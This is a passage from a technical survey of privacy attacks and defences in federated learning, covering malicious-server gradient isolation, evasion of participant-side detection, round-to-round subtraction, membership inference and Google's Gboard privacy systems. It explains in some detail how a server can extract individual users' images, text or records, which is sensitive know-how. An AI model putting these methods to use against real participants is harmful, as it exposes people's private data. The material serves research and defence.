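Suppose three images from the target class have feature values of 2, 3 and 5, the threshold is 2.5 and $\beta$ is 1,000. Their scores are −500, 500 and 2,500. The model's predicted probabilities for the target class are effectively 0, 1 and 1, so the errors are −1, 0 and 0. The last two images contribute nothing to the gradient, so the server receives the first image's gradient on its own.

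The server has to choose the threshold before it sees the images, so it can only aim to have one image below it. Suppose $M$ images belong to the target class and the server knows how the feature is distributed. It places the threshold so that each image has a chance of $q = 1/M$ of falling below. Any of the $M$ images can be the one that does, as long as the others all stay above, so the chance of isolating exactly one is

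$$M q\,(1-q)^{M-1} = \left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right)^{M-1}$$

The chance of isolating an image is 50% when two images share a label, 39% for ten and 37% for 65, and it never falls below $1/e$, or about 36.8%. It levels off because the server moves the threshold as the number of images, $M$, grows, keeping an average of one image below it. In theory, then, a malicious server could isolate an image about as often from a class with 65 images as from a class with ten. The threshold does not have to be exact. If the feature follows a normal distribution and $M$ is 65, an error of 0.3 standard deviations in either direction still leaves a 26 to 29% chance.

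Images from other classes are a bigger problem for the attacker. If one of them has a feature value above the threshold, the model wrongly assigns it to the target class with certainty, and the large error adds that image's gradient to the mixture. The attack therefore needs a feature whose value is below the threshold for all the other classes. Wen and colleagues found that such features appear naturally in the later rounds of training, especially among features with a high average value. They left open how to attack earlier rounds.

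### The phone-scale experiment

Wen and colleagues simulated an attack on phones, where the server cannot expect to see the same device twice. The server learned the feature's distribution from one group of users and attacked another. The first group had between 50 and 225 users, each with 10 ImageNet photographs, four of them from the target class. The server used class fishing and one division to get the average features of each user's four target images. From these averages it estimated each feature's mean and spread, and chose the feature whose values looked most like a normal distribution.

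It then sent the feature-fishing model to 100 other users with 10 photographs each. Exactly one photograph was isolated in 39% of cases. The whole distribution of outcomes is very close to what the formula predicts for a server that knows the distribution perfectly:

| Photographs below the threshold | Experiment | Prediction for $M = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 18% | 19% |
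| 3 or more | 8% | 7% |

The choice of feature mattered, since a randomly chosen one isolated a single photograph in only 19% of cases.

The conditions were easier for the attacker than in a real phone system. All ten photographs of each attacked user came from the target class, so no images from other classes could interfere. Wen and colleagues also attacked the users one at a time, without summing their updates. Secure aggregation would slow the preparation, because the server would get one average per cohort instead of one per phone and would need 50 rounds to collect 50 averages. A server with similar public images could estimate the distribution from those instead.

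After isolating a photograph's gradient, an attacker still has to recover the picture through gradient matching. Wen and colleagues counted a photograph as isolated if the update pointed in almost the same direction as its gradient. They used a ResNet-18 with stored normalization averages, one of the configurations that Valadi and colleagues later found vulnerable.

None of the image experiments discussed here shows that the attack works on a sum over thousands of phones. The secure-aggregation test in *ARES* used ten participants, with 320 or 640 images in total. Chu, Geiping and colleagues (2023) report in *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* that they extracted chosen text sequences from sums over extremely large groups. Their attack alters a language model so that it picks out sequences containing a sensitive phrase, such as "my credit card number is", and encodes them in the update.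 A rare phrase is easier to isolate than a photograph from a common class, because few other people in the cohort will have typed it.

Feature fishing also exposes some people more than others. The attack is designed so that the image below the threshold has the most unusual feature value, and Wen and colleagues warn that such outliers can come from under-represented groups.

### Isolating many examples at once

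Feature fishing applies one threshold and recovers at most one example per update. A fully connected layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a malicious server can apply a different threshold at each. In *ARES*, every neuron in the chosen layer computes the same weighted sum but has a different bias. Suppose three images have sums of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, and four neurons respond to sums above 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The first neuron responds to all three images and the second only to the last two. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves the image with a sum of 0.2, and the usual division recovers the layer's input for that image.

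Labels have almost no effect on this sorting. *ARES* reports nearly the same reconstruction quality on batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images whether a participant held all the classes or only a few. Two examples now collide if their sums fall between the same pair of thresholds, and adding neurons makes collisions less likely.

In an image classifier, the recovered input is only a set of features. To turn these back into a picture, the *ARES* server fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and sets the later ones to pass their inputs through unchanged. It then searches for the simplest image that would have produced the recovered values, which works because photographs compress well. On batches of 256 ImageNet photographs, it reached an average PSNR of 41.6 dB, compared with 12.5 dB for Fishing, which targets a single photograph. However, the networks had only four layers, and in the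 secure-aggregation test the server gave each participant a different set of active filters. Participants would have noticed this if they had compared their copies of the model. The test therefore does not show that the attack would work on summed updates if everyone received the same altered model.

Whatever its threshold, a neuron can single out only examples on the outer edge of the batch. If three patients differ only in age and are 30, 50 and 70, a neuron can respond to only the youngest or only the oldest, but never only the 50-year-old. When records have few measurements, relatively few examples lie on that edge. Subtracting recovered examples gets around this limit, because without the 30-year-old, the 50-year-old is on the edge.

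In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, a malicious server sets the biases so that planned shares of neurons respond to one, a few or many examples, so the subtraction can continue. The attack recovered 98% of examples in batches of 300 without outside data. They report that an earlier attack, which recovered only isolated examples, recovered about half of a batch of 100 with 1,000 neurons. Their attack needs only one round, so it works even against phones that participate only once, provided the model starts with a fully connected layer.

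For tables of records, an attacker also has to know when it has succeeded, because a blend of two patients' records can look like a plausible third. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, in which the server changes the last layer's weights between rounds and so changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. If only one record falls in the gap between two thresholds, the gradient for that gap changes in size but not in direction. If several records do, their mixture changes, so the direction generally changes too.

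With this test, the server recovered all 2,048 records of one participant in 11 rounds and never mistook a blend for a real record. An earlier method had produced about 1,000 correct records and 430 false ones after four rounds, with no way to tell them apart. Because the attack needs repeated access to one participant, it threatens institutions more than phones.

A malicious server can also attack language models. *Decepticons* (2022) altered a transformer's parameters and recovered text from updates that covered several users and long sequences. The alteration switches off the attention layers, which normally mix information between words, so each word's contribution to the update stays separate.

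### Whether participants can detect an altered model

Du and colleagues dismiss malicious-server attacks as easy to detect, while *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026) describe them as possibly detectable if participants can inspect the model. For most attacks in this section, the inspection would be simple. Class fishing leaves only one nonzero row of weights in the last layer. An inserted layer does not match the model the participant expects, and standard machine-learning software will either report an error or ignore the layer.

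*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of detection. It notes that making convolutional layers pass images through unchanged requires altering about 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18. A participant can find this change by looking for filters with a single non-zero entry. The same check should catch *ARES*, which uses such filters in every convolutional layer except the first, though checking only the first layer would miss it.

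They also proposed a test that looks at the gradients instead of the weights. For every layer $W$, the participant computes the length of each example's gradient and compares the longest with all the others combined:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W}\ \frac{\max_i \|\nabla_W \ell_i\|}{\sum_i \|\nabla_W \ell_i\| - \max_i \|\nabla_W \ell_i\|}$$

If ten examples have gradients of equal length, the ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11. If one has length 10 and the other nine have length 0.1, the ratio is about 11. It is infinite for the fishing attack, because the other gradients vanish. When Garov and colleagues weakened the attack until the ratio looked normal, it stopped working. An honest model can also have a high ratio, for example when it overfits. Garov and colleagues consider the high ratio useful there too, since such a model does expose one example, whatever the server intended.

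The ratio is less useful on a phone that holds only one example. There is nothing to compare the example with, so the ratio is infinite even for an honest model. It also misses some attacks completely. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that the ratio stayed near zero for an attack that sorts many examples by threshold, because no single example dominates.

Wang and Li propose a broader check, in which the participant trains the new model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and watches for abnormal jumps in the weights and in the output of the normalization layers. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Their measure of abnormality stayed below 4,000 for a normally trained ResNet-18, but was about 100 billion for the last layer's biases under the fishing attack. However, fishing is one of the easiest attacks to spot, and a threshold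 that allows normal values in the thousands could miss subtler changes.

### Hiding the alteration

Garov and colleagues also built an attack called SEER that is meant to pass these checks. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder on similar data of its own, instead of setting weights by hand. It trains them so that the decoder reconstructs the image with a hidden property it has chosen, such as being the darkest in the batch, and cancels every other image's contribution. No image stands out in the gradient the participant sees, because the separation happens only inside the decoder. The model's D-SNR values were indistinguishable from those of ordinary networks.

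SEER also beats the $1/e$ limit when it attacks one participant at a time. Batch normalization makes the model's output for each image depend on the rest of its batch, so the model can respond to how an image compares with the others. Several images or none may fall below a fixed brightness threshold, but a batch almost always has one darkest image. In batches of up to 512, exactly one image had the hidden property more than 90% of the time. Under secure aggregation, each participant normalizes its own batch, so the server needs a fixed threshold to choose among participants, and the chance of isolating exactly one image falls back to about $1/e$.

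Wang and Li argue that an attack cannot be both highly effective and well hidden, and that SEER works only under conditions that real systems rarely meet. They say that modern architectures have largely replaced batch normalization with methods that normalize each image separately, and that local training under FedAvg overwrites the weights the decoder depends on. Both points are plausible, and the second matters most for phones, which tend to take several local steps to reduce communication. Both are weaker for hospitals, because the X-ray simulation by Hatamizadeh and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with batch normalization, and a consortium with fast connections can run FedSGD. Even without batch normalization, an attacker has the $1/e$ chance.

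Another approach limits what the server can read, so participants don't have to recognise the attack. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if at least a set number of honest participants contributed a non-zero value to it. This would block attacks that make every gradient except the target's exactly zero. A server could probably get round it by making the other contributions tiny instead of zero. The protocol also reveals which entries each participant contributed to, and for some text models this is enough to show the words someone typed.

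### Whether phones or hospitals are better placed to check

A hospital is better able than a phone to detect a manipulated model and respond to it. It receives the model in almost every round, so it can compare each version with the previous one and would easily notice a last layer suddenly full of zeros. A phone usually receives only one model and has nothing to compare it with. A hospital also has enough data for Wang and Li's check, which needs 128 examples, while a phone with ten photographs would have to rely on noisier statistics. If a hospital finds something suspicious, it can keep a copy of the model, show it to the other members and enforce its contract with the operator.

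These advantages help only if somebody at the hospital runs the checks. Diana and colleagues assume that participants apply whatever model they receive without verifying it, and a small clinic that installs a vendor's software may do the same. The hospital also has more to lose from a missed attack, because a server whose attack goes unnoticed can try again in the next round.

Phones depend on the operator's own software for any check, but an attack on them can still be easier to detect than an attack on silos. To fish for data in a secure sum without sending different models to different phones, the server has to send the same altered model to the whole cohort. If 6,500 phones receive it, a researcher who controls one of them and saves the model could find the alteration.

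## How repeated rounds add to what is learned

A hospital takes part in nearly every round, so a server or a fellow member can observe it hundreds or thousands of times, while a phone may take part only once. A malicious server can use what it learned from a hospital in one round to choose the model it sends in the next. An honest-but-curious server cannot do that, but it can compare rounds and may learn from several sums of updates what it could not learn from one.

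### Searching one institution's data

In feature fishing, only images below a threshold contribute to the gradient, and a single attempt isolates one image about 37% of the time. Against an institution, the server can move the threshold after each round, in what Wen and colleagues call a binary attack. Suppose a hospital computes its gradient on the same four scans every time, all with the same label, and their feature values are 1, 3, 6 and 10:

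| Round | Threshold | Scans below it | Average feature value the server recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher than any scan | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get each average, which it uses as the next threshold. Every scan below the threshold has an error of −1, so the server can use the bias gradient to count the scans left and decide when to stop. After the third round, it has the gradient of a single scan and can try to invert it.

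If the feature values are evenly spread, each round roughly halves the group, and isolating one of $n$ images takes about $\log_2 n$ queries. In the worst case, each threshold removes only one image, and the search takes about $n$ queries. Wen and colleagues tested the attack on 50 simulated users for each batch size, giving each user images from a single class. They needed an average of eight queries to isolate one of 256 images, which equals $\log_2 256$.

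Recovering every image takes longer. In the example, a fourth round with a threshold of 8 gives the server the summed gradient of scans 1, 3 and 6. Subtracting the sum from round 2 leaves the gradient of scan 6, and similar subtractions give the other two. Wen and colleagues estimate that recovering all $n$ images takes about $n \log n$ queries on average and $n^2$ at worst, or roughly 2,000 and 65,000 for 256 images. Both figures look too high for a server that reuses its earlier results. Each new threshold splits one group in two, and $n$ images can be split only $n - 1$ times, so about 256 queries should be enough.

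Even 256 queries are a lot, because a round spent on the altered model contributes almost nothing to training. Wen and colleagues give a training run of more than 100 rounds as a realistic example. That is more than enough to isolate one image from a dataset of any size, but this attack could extract only about 100 images in that many rounds. Diana and colleagues showed, for tables of records, that a server can extract data much faster by applying many thresholds at once.

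Secure aggregation adds few queries to the search for one image. If five hospitals each had 256 images with the same label, the sum of their gradients would be like the gradient of a batch of 1,280, and the search would take about ten queries instead of eight. The server would not know which hospital the image came from.

The search always follows the lower group, so it isolates the image with the lowest value first. Wen and colleagues estimate that this takes about $\log n$ queries, compared with $n \log n$ for an image in the middle. Subtraction narrows the gap, since thresholds of 5 and 8 and the first round's total are enough to isolate scan 6. But the subtraction is exact only if the hospital used identical data in both rounds. The outlier's gradient arrives alone and needs no subtraction, so patients with unusual scans are still the most exposed.

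The attack would often be harder than it looks here, partly because the hospital is assumed to use the same images every time. If it draws 32 new scans from an archive of 50,000 in each round, the previous round's average describes different patients, so the server cannot use it to narrow the search. The server can still estimate how the feature is distributed from the averages it has collected. If the estimate is good, it would have a 37% chance of isolating an image in each round, and about a 99% chance of isolating at least one in ten rounds. Changing the batch therefore prevents a systematic search of the archive but not the occasional exposure of a patient.

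The other assumption is that the hospital takes a single gradient step, since Wen and colleagues work mainly with FedSGD. The server puts a large weight on the feature (1,000 in the experiments), and this weight multiplies the isolated image's gradient on its way to the earlier layers. The first local step can therefore change the features so much that later steps no longer sort the images by the same threshold. The server receives only the total update, so several local steps would probably spoil the search.

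An isolated gradient also does not guarantee a clear image. With batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, the best reconstruction in each batch averaged 17.4 dB with the search and 14.0 dB without it. Both averages are below the 18 dB that Du and colleagues required to count an image as recovered.

### Subtracting one round from another

The server can also exploit repetition without altering the model. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three people. Their updates are 4, 7 and 9, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, 20. In the next round the third person is offline, the other two send almost the same updates, and the sum is 11. The server subtracts 11 from 20 and gets 9, the third person's update.

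The server can do this even if no round includes everyone. If the three people take part in pairs, it receives three sums:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11\\16\\13\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row shows who took part in one round. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives $2x_1 = 8$, so the first person's update is 4. Subtracting 4 from the first and third sums then gives the other two updates.

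If all three people take part in every round, every row is (1, 1, 1), so the server gets the same equation each time and cannot solve for three unknowns. A consortium whose members never miss a round is therefore safe from this kind of subtraction, but a single absence makes it possible. If four of five hospitals report in one round and all five in the next, the server can estimate the fifth hospital's update and can identify which hospital was missing.

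The estimate is good only if the other updates barely change between rounds. According to So and colleagues, this should happen when the model is close to convergence or the server keeps sending out the same model. Hospitals that train on a different small batch in each round send different updates even when the model stays the same, so subtracting one round's sum from another's gives a much poorer estimate.

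So and colleagues show that if a server picks a fixed share of $N$ users at random in each round, and their updates do not change between rounds, it can almost certainly separate all the updates after $N$ rounds. With 100 users, an ordinary training run is long enough. With 4.21 million phones, the server would need at least 4.21 million sums, but training lasts only a few thousand rounds. Two random cohorts of 6,500 phones would share only about ten, so subtracting one sum from the other leaves a mixture of nearly 13,000 updates. The groups most at risk have tens or hundreds of members and sample some of them each round, as a large consortium might.

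To prevent the leak, So and colleagues choose cohorts so that any total the server can work out by combining sums covers at least $T$ participants. If participants always took part in fixed pairs, for example, the server could learn a pair's total but never one participant's update. A higher $T$ gives more protection but leaves fewer participants in the average round, which slows training.

A server may not know which devices took part in each round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work this out from the summed updates and counts of how often each device trained, such as three times in the last ten rounds. Operators collect these counts to check that training does not drain batteries. Each device's participation pattern must fit both the sums and its counts, and with enough rounds only one pattern does.

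In simulations with up to 1,024 users, of whom a tenth took part in each round, Lam and colleagues recovered the full record of which users took part in each round. The method also worked in nearly all the settings they tried when 100 users trained a small image classifier for 200 rounds with FedAvg, because it treats the variation between a user's updates as noise and recovers the user's average update. When each user had a single image, inverting the sum of 32 users' gradients gave a PSNR of 6.1 dB, compared with 36.5 dB for one separated gradient.

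In most of these tests the server kept the model fixed between rounds, which makes it a malicious server, though the deviation is subtle. A hospital could notice that it had received the same model twice, but a phone probably would not. The attack also needs each device to return many times and the server to link that device's usage counts over time. A phone that trains once and keeps no lasting identifier meets neither condition.

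### Grouping records when everyone is present

Subtraction fails against a consortium with perfect attendance, but other attacks can still use its repeated sums. Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023), in *SRATTA*, describe one that recovers records and then works out which of them came from the same institution. The attacker alters nothing and needs only the shared model after each round, so it can be the server or any member. The network must start with a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU. The attack works as follows:

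1. For every neuron in every round, the attacker divides the change in the weights by the change in the bias. If only one record activated the neuron, the result is that record. The attacker keeps the results that look like real data, such as images in which every pixel has one of the 256 permitted values.
2. Where several records activated a neuron, the attacker looks for a small set of recovered records that could together have produced the change.
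3. It checks which of those records activate the neuron in the model that the server sent out at the start of the round.

The last step groups records by hospital. Suppose records X, Y and Z all contributed to a neuron's change, but only X activates it in the starting model. Y and Z can have activated the neuron only after training on X changed it, and that happened only in the copy of the model at X's hospital. All three records must therefore come from the same hospital. Each round can add more such links, and groups that share a record merge into one.

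Marchand and colleagues ran their tests with five institutions that each had 100 records and took five local steps per round. They repeated a 20-round training run 20 times, as developers often do to find the best learning rate, which gave the attacker 400 rounds to analyse. The attack recovered between 28% and 59% of the records, depending on the dataset. More rounds and more runs improved the attack, while larger batches and more local steps weakened it. If the attacker knows that one patient in a group attended a particular hospital, it knows that the others did too.

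An institution can protect itself by discarding its change to any neuron that only a few of its records activated. With a limit of four, recovery fell to almost zero and accuracy hardly changed. Taking only one local step per round also prevents the grouping, because every record is then run through the starting model, but it makes the records themselves easier to recover.

### How leakage accumulates

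Elkordy and colleagues showed that a whole training run can reveal at most their bound for a single round's sum, multiplied by the number of rounds the participant joined, about that participant's data. For five hospitals and gradients that vary in 10,000 directions, the main term of the single-round bound is 1,610 bits. Over 2,000 rounds, this comes to about 3.2 million bits, or roughly the information in 2,300 CIFAR-10 images. For a phone that joins one cohort of 6,500, the bound is 1.1 bits.

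Larger cohorts reduce the leakage in each round, but they also make each phone take part more often. Suppose a run has $T$ rounds and draws cohorts of $K$ phones from a population of $P$. The average phone takes part $TK/P$ times, and the main term is about $d^*/2K$ each time, so the total is about

$$\frac{TK}{P} \times \frac{d^*}{2K} = \frac{T d^*}{2P}$$

The cohort size cancels out, so over a long run the ceiling for the average phone depends on the number of rounds and the size of the population. With 2,000 rounds and 4.21 million phones, it is about 3.4 bits, a millionth of the hospital's. Phones that take part more often than average have a proportionally higher ceiling.

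These figures are upper limits, and the hospital's may be far above the real leakage, because later rounds partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. But when Elkordy and colleagues measured the leakage in simple models, it grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They also found that a protocol that leaks less per round can leak more in total if it needs more rounds. To reach 85% accuracy on handwritten digits, FedSGD needed more rounds than FedAvg and leaked 0.11% of a participant's data, compared with 0.058%. For a dataset of 1,200 digits, that is about 1.3 images' worth compared with 0.7.

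### Early and late rounds

Adding up rounds in this way treats them all alike, but gradient inversion becomes much harder as training goes on. Du and colleagues found that their attacks worked mainly while the models were still inaccurate. They explain this by measuring how sharply the gradient changes when the input changes slightly. Early in training the gradient changes smoothly, so an attacker can improve a guess step by step. Later it changes abruptly, and the attacker's search gets stuck.

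*Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) also reports that attacks on location histories generally became less successful in later rounds, and attributes this to gradients revealing less as the model converges. *CENSOR* (2025) describes the same decline over only five rounds, even though the victim's update came from a single image.

These findings are compatible with leakage that keeps growing. Elkordy and colleagues estimated how much information an update contains, and in their short runs the amount hardly changed from round to round. Du and colleagues tested whether gradient matching could reconstruct an image from an update. A late update may therefore still contain information that gradient matching cannot extract but another attack can.

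Some attacks work better later in training. The simulated X-ray federation leaked clearer images in later rounds, and feature fishing becomes easier as training progresses, so a malicious server may have reason to wait.

The early rounds matter more for hospitals because hospitals take part in all of them. If a model were vulnerable for its first 15 rounds, as one of Du and colleagues' classifiers was, every hospital in the consortium would take part while it was vulnerable. In a 2,000-round run on phones, those 15 rounds would include less than 1% of the places in cohorts. A consortium could shorten the vulnerable period by starting from a model trained on public data, although the X-ray result shows that a pretrained model can leak as well.

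### Following one record through training

Membership inference gains more from repeated rounds than reconstruction does, because the attacker already has the record and can test it on every version of the model. A model's loss is usually lower on records it has trained on. An attacker with only the final model could compare a record's loss with the typical loss on unseen records, but an unseen record can also have a low loss if it is easy to predict. Tracking the loss across rounds is a better test because it shows how the model's response to the record changed during training.

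*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks of this kind. The attacker follows the protocol and can be the server, which sees each participant's model, or another participant, which sees only the shared model. In their example, the average losses on members and non-members moved clearly apart after about 60 rounds, with or without a defence. Bai and colleagues argue that defences designed to protect only the final model are therefore inadequate, and that adding noise throughout training makes it hard to keep the model accurate.

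They also found that when only some participants use a defence, it can make their records easier to trace to them. Without any defence, the target's records and other participants' records have similar losses because the shared model has trained on both, so it is difficult to tell whose record is whose. If only the target limits how closely its model fits its own data, its records start to look different from the others'. A hospital that adopts a defence alone could therefore make its patients harder to distinguish from people outside the consortium but easier to distinguish from other members' patients.

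Dividing a person's data among several institutions does not necessarily hide whether it was used in training. *Res-MIA* (2026) cites an earlier study of cross-silo training in which an attacker inferred this by combining signals over many rounds. The attack still worked under some defences.

A server that trains a model across phones also has every version of it, and can test a record on all of them. But the record influences training only in the rounds when its owner's phone takes part, and its contribution is then summed with those from thousands of other phones. The number of rounds the attacker can watch therefore matters less than the number of rounds that used the record. A hospital that trains on its whole archive in every round uses each patient's record hundreds or thousands of times.

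### How phone systems limit repetition

The operator of a phone system can limit how often each device takes part, and Google has published figures for its Android keyboard, Gboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe a timer on each phone that prevents it from taking part again until a set time after it contributes. The phone enforces this limit itself, so the server does not need to identify it.

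The result is a minimum separation, the smallest number of rounds between two contributions from the same phone. It has a ceiling, which is the population divided by the cohort size. For a model that predicted the next word in Spanish as used in Spain, Xu and colleagues estimated a population of 4.21 million phones and used cohorts of 6,500:

$$\frac{4{,}210{,}000}{6{,}500} \approx 647$$

If every phone took part once before any took part again, each would wait about 647 rounds between turns, the maximum possible if all phones wait equally long. With a 24-hour timer, the smallest gap was 313 rounds. In a run of 2,000 rounds, a phone could then take part up to seven times, compared with four at the maximum gap.

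Xu and colleagues generally found that the gap grew in proportion to the timer until it neared the ceiling, so a 48-hour timer might have brought the gap close to the ceiling here. But a longer timer leaves fewer phones eligible at any moment, which can slow training. Xu and colleagues changed the timer only in steps of 24 hours because the number of available phones rises and falls over the day.

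The maximum separation between a phone's contributions is much shorter in small populations. With a million phones and cohorts of 6,500, it cannot exceed about 153 rounds, so a phone could take part about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. Gboard trains separate models by language and region, with estimated populations between 0.8 and 16.6 million, so users of less common languages may contribute many more times than others.

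Google has since moved the repetition off the phone. In the system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and training takes place in sealed server hardware. All the data is there before training starts, so the program can space out the uses of each upload evenly. The two systems compare as follows for English-language models with cohorts of 6,500, after 5,000 rounds:

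| | Earlier system, 144-hour timer | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds in which one device's data was used | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum separation | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |

The new separation is about as long as the 11.8 million uploads allow. The old system fell well short of its maximum because the server could choose only from phones that happened to be available, and some were available much more often than others. For example, about 35.5 million phones were available at some point while a Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds in the old system, but only 8.5 million contributed. They filled about 19.5 million places, an average of 2.3 each. In the new system, 17.8 million phones supplied data for a run of the same size, an average of 1.1 uses each.

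Even the old limits would hinder attacks that depend on repetition. Finding one of 256 images took eight queries on unchanging data. A Gboard phone might have contributed eight times in 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart, and its owner would have typed new messages in between. In the new system, the data stays the same between uses, but the operator cannot send the system an altered model at will, because the hardware runs only programs that Google has published in advance. The operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

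## Protections in phone-scale systems

Requiring a minimum gap between the rounds a phone takes part in limits how often its data enters training, but not how much each contribution reveals. Operators reduce this exposure by adding random noise, which normally makes a model less accurate. Phone-scale training can tolerate a lot of noise because each round combines updates from thousands of people.

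### Why a large cohort makes noise affordable

In central differential privacy, the server adds noise once to the sum of the $m$ clipped updates $\Delta_k$, each of length at most $C$, and then divides by $m$:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k + \text{noise}\right)$$

In each entry of the sum, the noise has a standard deviation of $zC$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier. One phone can change the sum by at most $C$, so $z$ determines how well the noise hides that phone. The model update uses the average over the cohort's $m$ phones, where the noise is only $zC/m$. If the operator doubles both the multiplier and the cohort, each phone is better hidden and the noise in the average stays the same.

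Xu and colleagues tested this on more than three of Gboard's language tasks by comparing two configurations:

| Phones per round | Noise multiplier | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.54 | 0.00108 $C$ |
| 6,500 | 7 | 0.00108 $C$ |

Final accuracy was similar, or slightly better with the larger cohort, although the noise was 13 times as large as the most one phone could contribute.

Google reports its guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy that uses a single number, $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ means more protection, and the values for successive releases add up. If a phone's update enters one noisy sum, $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, which is about 1.7 for a multiplier of 0.54 and 0.01 for a multiplier of 7. Five hospitals that used a multiplier of 7 would have noise of 1.4 $C$ in their average, 1,300 times as much as the 6,500 phones with the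 same multiplier.

If the noise is added only once, somebody has to be trusted to add it. If each phone instead added enough noise to hide its own update, the noise in the sum would be $\sqrt{m}$ times as large, or about 81 times for 6,500 phones. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, note that this kind of local noise provably limits how useful the results can be.

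Large cohorts also use up the population faster. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly and colleagues calculated the effect for 10 million phones. For the same total number of contributions, fewer rounds with larger cohorts gave a better signal-to-noise ratio. But the ratio dropped abruptly whenever extra rounds required some phones to contribute one more time. With cohorts of 6,500, for example, 1,538 rounds use almost every phone once. Another round would reuse some phones, so the noise would have to be large enough to cover two contributions.

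### Gboard's earlier system

Google released its first Gboard language model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, for next-word prediction in Spanish. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had launched more than twenty such models. These were small networks of 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters that suggested the next word or ranked the possible words while someone typed. The phones clipped their updates, and the server added noise.

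Many private training methods get their guarantee partly from choosing participants at random, because an attacker then cannot be sure who took part. Google could not rely on this, because it had little control over which phones were available. It used DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds noise to running totals of the updates instead of adding fresh noise to each round. After seven rounds, the server can build the total from a noisy sum of rounds 1 to 4, another of rounds 5 and 6, and a noisy copy of round 7. The total then contains three portions of noise instead of seven. Over 2,000 rounds, it never contains more than ten. However, each update enters several of these sums, so each portion of noise has to be larger.

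The guarantees varied widely between languages. These next-word models all used cohorts of 6,500 and a noise multiplier of 7:

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most contributions from one phone | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |
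| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |

Users in Portugal had the weakest protection even though their model trained for the fewest rounds, because there were so few of them that the same phones had to take part in training more than once.

At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, Xu and colleagues convert a $\rho$ of 0.25 to an $\varepsilon$ of 4.49, and a $\rho$ of 1.86 to an $\varepsilon$ of 13.69. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), the field considers an $\varepsilon$ of 10 reasonable and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 strong, so the model for Portugal, at 13.69, missed even the looser standard. By February 2024, Google had more than 30 models with formal guarantees, and the strongest had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.994. These guarantees cover all the data on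 one device, so a person who uses two phones gets a weaker guarantee.

Only two of the language models that Xu and colleagues launched, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. The masking protocol made training notably slower and was harder to run with the large cohorts that the noise required. The US English model's $\rho$ fell from 1.31 to 0.25 when Google trained it with secure aggregation, but the improvement came from other changes. The new run was half as long, started from a model pretrained on public web pages, and made phones wait 144 hours between contributions instead of 48.

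### What users had to trust the server for

For the other language models, Google's server received each phone's update without noise. Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes a service provider who applies the method correctly. The guarantee protected users against the engineers who could open the intermediate models, but not against the server. Clipping gave no protection against gradient inversion, because it shortens an update without changing its direction, and attacks like Geiping and colleagues' use only the direction.

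Users therefore depended on Google's internal controls. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, explain that a team separate from Gboard ran the service, which combined updates immediately and did not log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Access lists, code review and multi-person approval enforced these rules. Such controls make it much harder for one curious employee to attack users, but nobody outside Google could verify them. With considerable effort, a phone's owner could check whether the software on the phone used secure aggregation, but not what the server did.

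Distributed differential privacy, which combines noise from each phone with secure aggregation, was meant to reduce this dependence. Google used it for a model that helps Android users select text. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues described the on-device noise as a further layer of protection, even against a malicious server. But in *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly and colleagues acknowledged that the noise in the text-selection models had been too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, leaving only empirical tests of what the models memorised. A malicious server could also have used fake devices to remove most of the noise protecting a target.

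### Encrypted uploads and published programs

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues published a replacement that no longer computes gradients on phones. It works as follows:

1. The phone prepares the training examples that a particular task needs.
2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service. It also checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy, which names every program that may process the data.
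3. It encrypts the examples, ties them cryptographically to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives decryption keys only to machines that are running the programs in the policy.
5. The training program computes the gradients, clips and sums them, adds noise, and releases only the noisy results to Google.

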